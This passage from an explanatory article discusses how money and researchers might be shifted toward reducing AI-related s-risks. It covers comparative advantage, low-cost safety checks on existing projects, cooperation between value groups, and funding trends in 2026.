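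A small donor who believes the first row and has, say, $1m to give should put all of it into s-risk work rather than copy the ideal split. The field's share is currently about 1%, and the whole $1m would leave it far below 10%. Only a funder large enough to bring the field close to its ideal share needs to worry about overshooting.

### Moving money

Going from $2.2m to $20m a year would mean finding good uses for about $18m more annually. The two organisations asked donors for only about $600,000 between them for 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk also ended 2024 with about £2.8m in cash and other current assets, more than it had spent that year, although some of this may have been set aside for grants. A funder who wanted to spend the extra $18m right away would have to pay to set up new organisations and train new researchers.

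A large transfer of money would therefore have to follow or accompany a transfer of people, though a donation to either organisation would not necessarily be wasted.

### Moving people

Gloor argues that alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks from AI. The most promising measures often depend on how advanced AI systems work and how companies train them. Alignment researchers know more about this than the people who have traditionally worked on s-risks, many of whom came to the subject through moral philosophy.

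People have a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others would to do it, even if they aren't the best at it. Suppose that in one year a technical specialist could produce either ten useful alignment results or two good ideas for preventing s-risks. In the same time, a colleague who thinks more about AI strategy could produce either six alignment results or three s-risk ideas.

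| | Alignment results | Or s-risk ideas | Alignment results given up per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specialist | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Strategist | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Alignment researchers who work on strategy should be the ones to switch to s-risks. Gloor likewise addresses alignment researchers who like to think about how the whole future might unfold, especially those who have already had some ideas about s-risks, and does not expect people absorbed in one technical problem to switch.

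Knowledge of AI is therefore only part of Gloor's case. Losing a brilliant researcher may hurt alignment most, so someone with few prospects in alignment might have a stronger comparative advantage in s-risk work, even if their ideas were not quite as good. Gloor acknowledges that the choice depends on a person's other options, their motivation, and whether they find the work tractable.

Part of the gap has closed since Gloor wrote. Four of the Center on Long-Term Risk's six researchers now do empirical work, mostly on language models. But four people cannot follow all the work in a field of 1,100, and Gloor warns alignment researchers not to assume that the s-risk community "has got it all covered". It may still be too early to know what safeguards the most advanced systems will need. If so, the immediate task for people with the right background is to watch for when s-risk work becomes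 tractable, which takes much less time than changing careers.

### Adding checks to existing projects

A third option keeps money and people where they are. AI safety teams could check whether each project might make the worst outcomes more likely, and change it if there is an easy way to avoid that. For instance, a team that trains AI systems on zero-sum games could test whether the systems become spiteful. A team that writes down what an AI should value could check that no single error would reverse those values.

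If everyone in AI safety spent 1% of their working time on such checks, or about two and a half days a year, the total would equal the work of 11 full-time people. That is nearly as many as work at the two s-risk organisations. This comparison overstates the value of the checks, because a few days' thought by a busy engineer is less useful than the same time from someone who has studied the problem for years. Somebody also has to work out which questions are worth asking, so a few more specialists could make everyone else's two and a half days far more productive.

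Checks are also easier to justify than transfers. Moving a researcher from alignment to s-risks makes sense only if the s-risk work is more valuable than their current work, while a two-day check just has to be worth two days of work. However, teams may come to treat checks as paperwork, or a poor check may give them false confidence that their project is safe.

### Portfolios and compromise

Gloor thinks that altruists who care about the long-term future should plan their work as a portfolio of projects that together serve the different values people in the movement hold. Each person would work on what they are relatively good at, and nobody would have to adopt a suffering-focused view. Gloor thinks s-risks belong in the portfolio unless they remain intractable even for the researchers best equipped to deal with them.

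People with other values could accept this out of ordinary consideration for others. As rules of thumb, Gloor suggests greatly benefiting other people's values when this takes little sacrifice, and avoiding great harm to them when this takes a reasonable sacrifice. Gloor argues that people who hope for a vast and happy future have a responsibility to take reasonable precautions against accidentally causing an s-risk, just as parents who want many children should take sensible precautions so that none of them will predictably be unhappy.

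Upside-focused and suffering-focused groups can both gain by cooperating. Suppose the upside-focused group has a budget of 90 and the suffering-focused group has 10. By spending 1 unit to add safeguards to projects it already runs, the larger group could do as much against s-risks as the smaller group could with 4. In return, the smaller group spends 2 units on a goal they share, such as preventing an AI-assisted coup. The larger group gets 2 units of spending on the shared goal in exchange for 1, while the smaller group gets 4 units' worth of work against s-risks in exchange for 2, plus whatever it gains from the shared goal.

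Under the compromise, everyone takes the cheapest measures against s-risks, and suffering-focused people support aims that others care about too. It covers only measures that are cheap for those others, who are the larger group. If the next safeguard cost the larger group 5 units and was worth 4 to the smaller one, no payment could make it attractive to both, and the smaller group would do better to spend the money itself. Bargaining, as in the moral parliament, therefore supports cheap safeguards more strongly than large transfers.

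Cooperation also requires some trust, because each group might be tempted to accept the other's help and quietly neglect its own part. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, where two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Safeguards that outsiders can inspect, such as published tests of a model's behaviour, reduce this risk.

### What funders did in 2026

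The Center on Long-Term Risk already shares some donors with the rest of AI safety. Its *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, lists Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its institutional donors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* records $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Macroscopic Ventures is not an entirely independent judge of the work, since Jonas Vollmer co-founded both it and the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering said at the end of 2025 that all its money came from individuals, though it was looking into other sources.

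Two calls for proposals in 2026 show where larger sums were going. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10m from the foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2m, for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. That is about four and a half times what the two s-risk organisations spend in a year. International agreements and independent checks on AI companies could well reduce s-risks, so the money belongs in the broad count. Neither call was specifically about s-risks, so s-risk projects would have had to compete under the funders' broader criteria.

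Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projects that wealth from AI will add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to Stan. The projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, which Anthropic has since done. If 1% of the new money went to AI safety, the field's total funding would grow from roughly $200m to $600m. The share going to s-risk work would fall from about 1% to less than 0.4% if its budget stayed the same, but 1% of the extra $400m would add $4m, almost tripling that budget.

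The money could also disappear if AI companies crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely these companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, have much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Since both men have supported the Center on Long-Term Risk through their funds, a crash would threaten s-risk work along with the rest of AI safety. Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled.
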